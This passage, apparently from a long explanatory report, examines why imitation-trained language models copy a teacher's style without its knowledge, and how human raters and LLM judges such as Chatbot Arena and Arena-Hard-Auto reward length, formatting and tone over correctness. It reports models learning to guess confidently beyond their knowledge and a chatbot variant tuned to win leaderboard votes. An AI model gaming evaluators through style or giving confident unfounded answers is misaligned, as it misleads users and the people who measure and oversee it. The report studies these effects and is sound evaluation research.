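where k is the number of known facts that the model had fitted, as a share of the whole training set, and u is the same for unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts, the model at first still answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right. By the time it had memorised the whole training set, this had dropped to 55.8%. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline, though the model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions.

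Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, and they supported this by showing that the damage spread to unrelated types of question. But the harm appeared mostly late in training. When they stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, leaving out the unknown facts made almost no difference. The Berkeley student models were trained for one epoch and had probably not reached the harmful stage, so this result does not explain their lower scores on factual questions.

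Kaplan and colleagues later found a different explanation for much of the damage. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes as names. If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do equal damage. With a million invented places, realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 percentage points, while codes lowered it by at most 4. The researchers concluded that a new fact mainly interferes with stored facts about similar things.

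This weakens the case that Gekhman and colleagues had observed learned guessing. But Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions whose answers the model had never known, not with facts it had forgotten. A 2024 experiment by Kang and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is closer to their claim. It found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data, so the model will answer confidently if those answers were confident.

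The most direct test so far comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke training answers into single claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter base model repeatedly to find out which claims it could recall. They then built three training sets from the same prompts. Each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the answers differed in how many of their factual claims the base model knew. Afterwards the researchers asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

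| Training claims that the base model knew | Biographies refused | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge refused often, as Schulman's argument predicts. Its caution also meant that it made fewer true statements in total. The half-known set did nearly as much harm as the wholly unknown one, which suggests that a teacher's answers can teach a student to guess even when they are not mostly beyond its knowledge. The experiment used one base model and answers written by people, so the size of the effect may differ for imitation models.

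Becker and colleagues also found some support for the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg proposed. They tested published versions from successive stages of the training of OLMo 3, an openly documented model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were supported. After further training, first on preferences and then by reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and 52% of its claims were supported.

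A student may lose some of its teacher's uncertainty even when it has the relevant knowledge. Training sets usually contain one answer per prompt, although the teacher might have given several. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that students trained this way spread their probability over a narrower range of answers than their teachers do. Giving the student the teacher's token probabilities does not always fix this. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines a method in which the teacher has extra evidence while it grades the student's text, so the student has to become just as certain without that evidence to match the teacher.

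### The superficial alignment hypothesis

This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that "alignment", meaning here the training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which format to use. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 high-quality examples and got a competitive assistant, which they named LIMA.

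Gudibande and colleagues held much the same view. They concluded that developers may want to avoid imitating better models such as ChatGPT, because imitation trains the student model to guess.

Critics argue that the hypothesis understates what fine-tuning does. On many tasks, scores keep rising with much more training. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) reasoned that if a model already had the ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out in full. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of the change is superficial, defined as what a model can gain from adjusting only its last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores. Those gains were not enough for good results on reasoning tasks such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

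Gekhman and colleagues found a milder exception when they compared a model fine-tuned only on facts the base model always got right with one fine-tuned on facts it sometimes got right. On new questions that the base model sometimes got right, the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. The format was the same for both models, so fine-tuning had also affected how well the model could use what it knew.

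The main recent defence is Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that critics and supporters have been talking past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Their replacement is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on a task T when it can use the model's parameters θ:

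C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, a prompt or changes to the parameters. If a short program is enough, the model must already have contained most of what the task requires.

A short program was often enough to adapt a base model. Without adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%. A program that short could hardly have contained the school mathematics needed for a gain of more than 40 points. For the same reason, a student's higher benchmark score after imitation does not by itself show that the teacher supplied the ability.

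The new definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend, partly because the hypothesis becomes weaker. Many tasks must need little added information, but others can need a lot. A 3-billion-parameter model in the same study needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that getting the highest possible score may take far more information than getting a good one. The evidence supports the hypothesis fairly well for factual knowledge and small datasets, but the strict version, in which fine-tuning teaches only format, looks wrong.

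### Three reasons a student falls short

A student may do worse than its teacher because it lacks knowledge, because it can't do enough computation before it answers, or because its training data was too small or too narrow. These causes call for different remedies. (Reasoning traces can also fail because the teacher's style of reasoning doesn't suit the student.)

Computation is the least obvious of these. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can compute before it must output another token. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) isolated this limit in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. Their teacher was a small model inside a search program that called it many times, kept track of the results and backtracked from dead ends. They trained a student of the same size on records of the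 search.

On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, the student performed worse than its teacher. More records, longer training and different formats did not close the gap. Larger students caught up, and a student of the original size could match a teacher that used a simpler search, at least on problems like those in its training data. In a separate test on arithmetic with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 steps did as well as one helped by a search program, while models that wrote only a few steps did far worse.

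Gai and colleagues also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. Their example is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of N points with one-way links. Checking a single link takes one simple lookup, and a search program can answer the whole question in at most N² lookups. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed depth, and under standard assumptions it can solve in one pass only problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

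Letting the model write a little working first does not help if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because there are then few enough possible texts for a fixed-depth circuit to check them all at once. Finding paths is among the hardest problems in the class NL. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven, no amount of training data can teach such a student to solve every case. The theorem concerns all inputs of every size, so we cannot infer from it how large the gap will be on ordinary questions.

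In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a model from Alibaba, solved 43.6% of competition mathematics problems when a program combined 85 calls to it. A student built from the same model and trained to imitate this teacher in a single call levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's parameters added little, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap. The teacher had no extra knowledge to pass on to the smaller student, because it consisted entirely of calls to that student's own base model. The larger student's result is less clear evidence, because that student may also have learned more mathematics in pre-training.

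The same ambiguity affects the Berkeley finding that larger base models made better students. Larger models usually know more and do more computation per token. But Wang and colleagues found large differences even among base models of nearly equal size, which probably came from what the models had learned in pre-training.

Other tests could separate the causes in a particular student:

| Cause | What should help without a larger model | Expected pattern of errors |
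|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Putting the relevant facts in the prompt | The student fails on rare facts however often one asks and however one words the question |
| Too little computation | More written steps, or several calls to the model | Accuracy falls as problems need more steps, even when the prompt contains every fact |
| Too little or too narrow data | More teacher answers, or more varied ones | The student does well on requests like its training data and badly on equally hard ones of other kinds |

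Knowledge and computation are not always separable. Calderon and colleagues (2026), cited by Becker and colleagues, found that models fail to recall facts more often than they fail to store them. Kaplan and colleagues note that reasoning before answering can sometimes help a model recall a fact it has stored. Evaluators should therefore let a student write out its reasoning before they conclude that it doesn't know something.

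## How human raters are misled

A student model that has learned its teacher's style but lacks the teacher's knowledge is likely to get high ratings from human raters. They notice the style at once, but they find the gaps in knowledge only if they check, which takes time or training that many raters don't have.

### What a rater can see in a minute

A rater can tell within a minute whether an answer is on topic, reads well and sounds confident. Checking whether a cited study exists or a piece of code runs takes longer, and raters who haven't studied the subject can't spot some errors, such as the differences the Berkeley student model invented between actor-critic methods and REINFORCE.

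A rater who can't check the content may have to judge an answer mostly by its tone and layout. These are reasonable clues when a person wrote the answer, because someone who uses a subject's vocabulary fluently has usually studied it. They are less reliable when the answer comes from a small model trained to imitate a stronger one, because the model can learn the style without learning as much about the subject.

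Raters would need a lot of time to check the answers they compare properly. Arena, the company behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, had AI search agents check more than 2 million factual claims from its users' conversations in 2026. Answers on its main text leaderboard contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. A pair of answers therefore contains about ten claims, one or two of them false. If each claim took three minutes to look up, checking them all before voting would take half an hour.

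### Answers with planted errors

To find out which errors raters miss, an experimenter has to know in advance where the errors are, so *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) added them to answers on purpose. It used 40 of the 80 questions that LMSYS had written for Vicuna, such as one asking for the most effective ways to deal with stress. It left out mathematics, code, estimation, role play and creative writing so that any member of the public could judge the answers.

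GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one kind was correct, and three others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. The last two had correct facts but a learner's English, with either spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts or bad advice. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

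The major errors were obvious. The sample answer on stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

Pairing every kind with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with excellent records on the site, and made them wait at least 20 seconds before voting. A second group of 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. These experts were required to have a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the questions' subjects. GPT-4 and Claude-1, a model from Anthropic, also judged the answers.

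The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains or loses points after each comparison. The ratings R₁ and R₂ of two kinds of answer predict the first one's expected score, with a tie counting as half a win:

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
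|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
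| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

The formula converts these ratings into expected scores. When both answers were about 100 words long, the crowd's ratings gave a correct answer an expected score of only 59% against one with several major errors, compared with 83% from the experts' ratings and 97% from GPT-4's. When the correct answer was half as long as the badly wrong one, the crowd favoured the wrong one, which had an expected score of 58%, compared with 31% from the experts' ratings.

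The crowd workers' votes were noisy, but they reacted to length quite consistently. Halving the length of an answer lowered its rating by 72 to 121 points, depending on the kind of answer, whereas random clicking would have pulled every rating towards 1000. Three major errors lowered the rating of a long answer by 66 points and that of a short one by 33. Experts, by contrast, penalised major errors more than brevity. Their ratings of a long correct answer fell by 270 points when major errors were added and by 133 when its length was halved.

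In the version published in 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, Wu and Aji conclude that evaluators prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are too short or ungrammatical. The scores support this only in part. The crowd did rate every kind of long, inaccurate answer above the short, correct one, but it preferred major errors to bad grammar by only 10 points, or 51% to 49%. The experts rated answers with a single invented name or wrong number above the short answers, but they rated answers with major errors below both the short answers and the ungrammatical ones. Disliking short answers is also partly reasonable, because 50 words hold less information than 100.

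The crowd workers might have noticed the errors but thought them less important than a full answer. To test this, the researchers had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, so they had mostly not noticed the errors or not tried to find them. Judging accuracy separately helped GPT-4 much more. In its overall judgments, it gave long answers with several minor errors 1206 points and short correct answers 1096. On accuracy alone, it gave the long answers 993 and the short correct ones 1158.

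The expert figures are less precise than the others. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so differences of a few dozen points could be due to chance. Individual votes also agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 between experts and the crowd and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4. One person's vote on one pair of answers therefore provides very little information, even when the average over many votes is sensible.

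The experts probably read more carefully than the crowd, since the questions needed no special knowledge. That is encouraging for anyone who can pay for careful raters. But a student model's errors can be much harder to spot than the flute yoga error, and on a technical question these experts might have done no better than the crowd.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known human ratings come from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They ask their own questions, which may make them care more about the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that they learn which two models they compared only after voting. The site combines these votes into one ranking, although most pairs of models are rarely compared and some never are.

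For this it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Suppose each language model has a strength s, a positive number, and the chance that model 1 beats model 2 is its share of their combined strength:

P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

If we write β for the logarithm of s and divide the top and bottom by s₁, this becomes

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂)) = σ(β₁ − β₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two strengths matters. The odds that model 1 wins are s₁/s₂, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B three times out of four (odds of 3) and B beats C three times out of five (odds of 1.5), A should beat C with odds of 4.5, or 82% of the time, even if the two have never met.

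The strengths come from a logistic regression on all the votes. For each vote i, let yᵢ be 1 if the answer on the left won and 0 if it lost, and let pᵢ = σ(β_left − β_right) be the predicted chance that it would win. The site chooses the strengths that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

This penalises giving a low probability to what happened, just as the fine-tuning loss does for tokens. Published scores are the same strengths on an Elo-like scale, where one unit of β is about 174 points.

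The regression does not account for why people voted as they did. If users prefer a model because it writes long answers with neat headings, its coefficient β rises just as it would if they preferred it for giving correct answers.

### Adding style to the regression

In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tried to separate the two by giving style its own terms. The predicted chance that the left answer wins became

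pᵢ = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where the four z values describe how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text. The regression estimates the γ values, the effect of each feature on votes, together with the strengths.

Each z starts as a relative difference. For length it is

(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

so an answer of 520 tokens scores only 0.02 against one of 500, while 40 tokens against 20 scores 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the four features so that their coefficients would be comparable.

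| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Chance of winning an even match with a lead of one unit | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

The third column is calculated from the formula. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only by one unit of normalised length, the longer answer wins with probability σ(0.249) = 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is in the regression, so much of the apparent effect of lists came from length.

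An advantage of 56 to 44 looks small. But a model that always writes longer answers has it in every vote, and it is worth about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale. Leading models are often closer together than that. Before the correction, five models shared sixth place, and afterwards they were between 4th and 18th:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for layout | Corrected for both |
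|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The three models that fell from sixth place are all smaller, cheaper models from companies that also had larger ones. Claude 3 Opus, a large model with a plainer style, rose from 16th to 10th. Rankings changed similarly on a subset of difficult prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. One would expect this pattern if the small models had learned to write like the large ones without being as capable. It doesn't show how they learned to write that way, since developers can also train a model directly on human preferences.

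The effect appears on more than one website and in more than one year. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard, for which users compare two answers during their ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users showed this preference for length even though 89% of them had a college degree. They also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought.

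Scale AI's data suggest that two unequal models can also look alike because people rarely ask for anything that reveals the difference. The company compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and most prompts were fairly easy. Only 4% were reasoning tasks and 12% were about code. Even raters who judged every answer perfectly would have missed much of the difference between the models.

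### What the correction cannot remove

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. It had not randomly assigned long and short versions of the same answer to different users, so the apparent effect of length may come from other differences between answers. For instance, an answer to a reasoning question that explains each step is longer and may also be better. The regression would then attribute votes to style that the answer had won on quality, and the correction would unfairly penalise models that explain their steps.

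The regression can also correct too little. It removes only the average effect of the features someone chose to count, such as headers and lists. The effect of anything else that misled the raters, such as an invented study or a false contrast between two algorithms, stays in β.

More fundamentally, style control does little to separate a good imitation from the original, because the style terms are all differences between two answers. If a student's answers match its teacher's in length and layout, as the Berkeley student's nearly did, every z is close to zero and the formula reduces to roughly σ(β_left − β_right), the version without style. Style control can still lower both models' scores relative to a terse competitor.

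### Llama 4 Maverick and the correction for tone

In April 2025 the leaderboard ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download, although Meta had just released the model with parameters that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Llama 4*, reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* says this put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

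The version Meta had released was different from the experimental one. In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed their rules and added the released model to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released model ranked 32nd on 12 April.

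This was a case of tuning a model for raters rather than of imitation, since nothing in the statement indicates that Maverick was trained to copy a stronger chatbot's answers. It is relevant because both versions belonged to the same model family, and optimising one for human preference apparently moved it about thirty places. The drop looks more dramatic as a rank than as a score. The Decoder pointed out that neighbouring scores often differed only marginally, and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems.

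Two weeks after the release, Arena extended the correction to tone. It added a count of emojis and had a Gemini model sort each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. With these features in the regression, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and the more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Enthusiasm differs from confidence, so this fits the earlier finding about authoritative tone only loosely, but in both cases a quality that doesn't indicate correctness can win votes.

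Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena attributes this to some users asking to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarding a chatbot that obliges. A correction that treats tone as separate from quality would take away credit for a good answer in these cases, because the user requested the harsh tone.

### When style helps the reader

Length and layout can also make an answer better. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. In a letter of condolence, tone is most of what matters. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. The concern is that raters may miss errors in a polished answer.

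The original ranking fairly summarizes which answers people liked, and the corrected ranking doesn't invalidate it. The original misleads when someone uses it as evidence that a model knows as much as its rivals, and the correction only partly fixes this problem.

Evaluators could measure correctness directly instead of estimating the effect of style and subtracting it. Wu and Aji tried this by collecting separate ratings, but their crowd workers could not tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones even when asked only about accuracy, so someone or something else has to check the answers.

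### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry method and style terms to rank models. According to Arena, the text, vision, search and document leaderboards each have versions with and without style control. Style control had apparently become the default for chat by August 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ranking without style control by default that month because style affected votes there differently.

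The company has kept adding terms to its regression as it finds new biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts a user's ongoing chat with one model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been chatting with, so the regression now has a term for each bias.

A bigger change followed on 14 July 2026, when Arena introduced a ranking that includes factual accuracy. Its system takes a random sample of comparisons, splits the answers into single claims and keeps those that one can check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins a second, factual contest, by a margin that depends on the gap. The regression finds the strengths β that best fit both sets of results:

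total loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factual contests

with w set to 25%, plus a small technical term that keeps the strengths from growing too large. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the contest is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. A model therefore never loses a factual contest by staying silent, though users will probably vote against it.

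Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's score with voters and its score for factuality, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Voter ratings had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models had stayed roughly the same over the previous year.

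Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Some loss is expected when two measures are nearly unrelated, since the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other. Most open-source models also lost points. This would fit the view that they have caught up more in style than in knowledge, but Arena did not sort models by training method.

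Because the factual score averages over claims, an answer with nine true but trivial statements and one false conclusion scores about 90%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also warns that the checking is pedantic and may not match what is most useful to people. But unlike style control, the score can distinguish a student from a teacher with the same style, provided that their answers contain different numbers of errors. Users have to turn the score on in a menu called "Corrections".

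## How language-model judges are misled by style

Style can mislead LLM judges, although they should be harder to mislead than crowd workers because they can read a long answer in seconds and have some knowledge of most subjects. When Wu and Aji planted major errors in answers, GPT-4 marked those answers down far more heavily than crowd workers did. But GPT-4's ratings of the Berkeley imitation models followed the same trends as the crowd's, and later experiments have found that judges' verdicts depend heavily on an answer's style.

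### How Arena-Hard-Auto produces a score

Many developers report results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts with an LLM judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it to predict Chatbot Arena's ranking for about $20 per model. They sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena's users into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The team kept prompts with at least six and drew two from each of 250 topics. A typical high-scoring prompt asks for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video.

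To test a model, the evaluator pairs its answer to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, then works through these steps:

1. It writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. It compares both answers with its own and corrects any mistakes it finds.
3. It considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and whether they leave out anything important.
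4. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

The judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. This gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry regression, the method behind Chatbot Arena's ranking, turns these verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline's score is 50 by definition.

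Under these instructions, concise answers should do well and headings should not matter. Li and colleagues tested this by running Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, with different instructions about style:

| Instruction to the model | Average length in tokens | Score | Score after style correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain with as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
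| Use as much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the score by 9 points, and forbidding the same model to use markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists, lowered it by 7. Some of the gain from detail may have been deserved, since a fuller answer can be a better one. The same request added only 2.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

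The last column uses the correction that LMSYS introduced for human votes. With it, no style instruction raised any of the three models above its ordinary score. But Llama's five scores still spanned 7 points, down from 16, so the correction removed the reward for padding without making the score independent of style.

### Agreement with voters and with answer keys

As its developers intended, Arena-Hard-Auto ranked 20 leading models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. But voters also respond to style, so a judge could match them partly by sharing their biases.

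Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, a paper later published at ICLR 2025, compared these two rankings with two collections of tests that have known answers, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM. They used eight leading models and calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | What they have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Known answers | 0.94 |
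| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | Preferences | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | – | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | – | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | – | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | – | 0.40 |

Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the usual formula, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because every correlation between a preference benchmark and a benchmark scored against an answer key was lower than both correlations between benchmarks of the same kind.

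Feuer and colleagues also replaced the technical prompts with questions from online forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's scores have little to do with subject matter. Strong models tend to be strong in many subjects, which would explain some of this, but one would expect a move from programming to history to reorder the models at least a little more. The choice of baseline and the wording of the judge's instructions had much larger effects.

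### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions to find out what its verdicts consisted of. The judge now had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before it gave an overall verdict. The team also told it not to favour longer responses. They ran this version with four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and measured how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion matched their overall scores:

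| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A model's style score predicted its overall score almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges give style far more weight than their instructions call for.

A correlation can't establish that, because the influence may run the other way. A judge that likes an answer overall may give it high marks on every criterion, as people often do. The team's own analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports this explanation. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly and about equally on one common factor, which the team named "quality". The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness and style verdicts on the same pair of answers, so the five criteria were not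 independent measurements.

The judge's instructions for scoring style were to reward varied vocabulary and a friendly tone, and to penalise long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. ChatGPT's style, which the Berkeley students had copied, is close to the opposite, yet the top-scoring model wrote very much like ChatGPT. Its sample answer about building a chatbot opens with "What a fantastic idea!", goes through several headed lists and ends by wishing the user luck. If such answers won on style, the judge was probably not following these instructions, and its "style" score may have been little more than a second overall score.

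### Wrong, brief and sarcastic answers

Changing the answers is a better way to find out what moves a judge. Feuer and colleagues took the top model's answers, altered all of them in one respect at a time and ran the benchmark again, this time with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge:

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland vocabulary | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
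| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an important error, and to less than 2 if every answer was sarcastic. The researchers introduced the errors by hand, for instance by changing a claim that something is always true into a claim that it is never true. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, such as adding sarcasm, with instructions to keep the meaning the same.

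The changes differed greatly in size, however. The published example of a wrong answer is several hundred words long, and one sentence in it now advises the user to keep data inconsistent. The sarcastic version of the same answer mocks the user in almost every line, because the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini to be rude and try to annoy the reader. Most people would reject that version too. The shortened answers had also lost helpful tips and code comments, so some of the 63% was a penalty for missing content.

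Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 penalized factual errors severely. The density of the errors may partly explain the difference from Feuer and colleagues' results. Wu and Aji's answers had about three major errors in 100 words or fewer, while Feuer and colleagues' had one error in a much longer text. A judge may detect that an answer is mostly wrong but miss, or barely penalize, a single false statement. A 13% deduction is far too small for a user who relies on that statement.

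### Small models that do well with a judge

For comparison with the judge's scores, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark". It combines 19 existing benchmarks, all with known answers, into 152,380 test items in three groups:

| Group | Items | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming |
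| Instruction following | 740 | Prompts with requirements that a program can check |
| Safety | 129,090 | Harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, social stereotypes, toxic language |

Despite its name, the "world knowledge" group also tests reasoning and code. In WMDP, one of the safety group's benchmarks, a model scores better by giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, so a weak model can seem safe because it doesn't know the answers.

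The team used SOS-Bench to compare ways of fine-tuning one base model, Llama 3 8B. One fine-tuning dataset, Magpie, contains prompts and answers written by already-tuned language models, so a model trained on it is an imitation model. Another, the Tulu 2 mixture, combines several older instruction datasets. Some models were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better-rated one more probable.

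| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 2 mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The Magpie student scored lower than the Tulu student in all three groups of SOS-Bench, yet the judge gave it four times the score. Further training with DPO more than doubled the Magpie student's score from the judge, to 40.8, but lowered its world knowledge score. Its safety score rose by 5 points, so the gain wasn't only in style, but no SOS-Bench score improved nearly as much as the judge's score.

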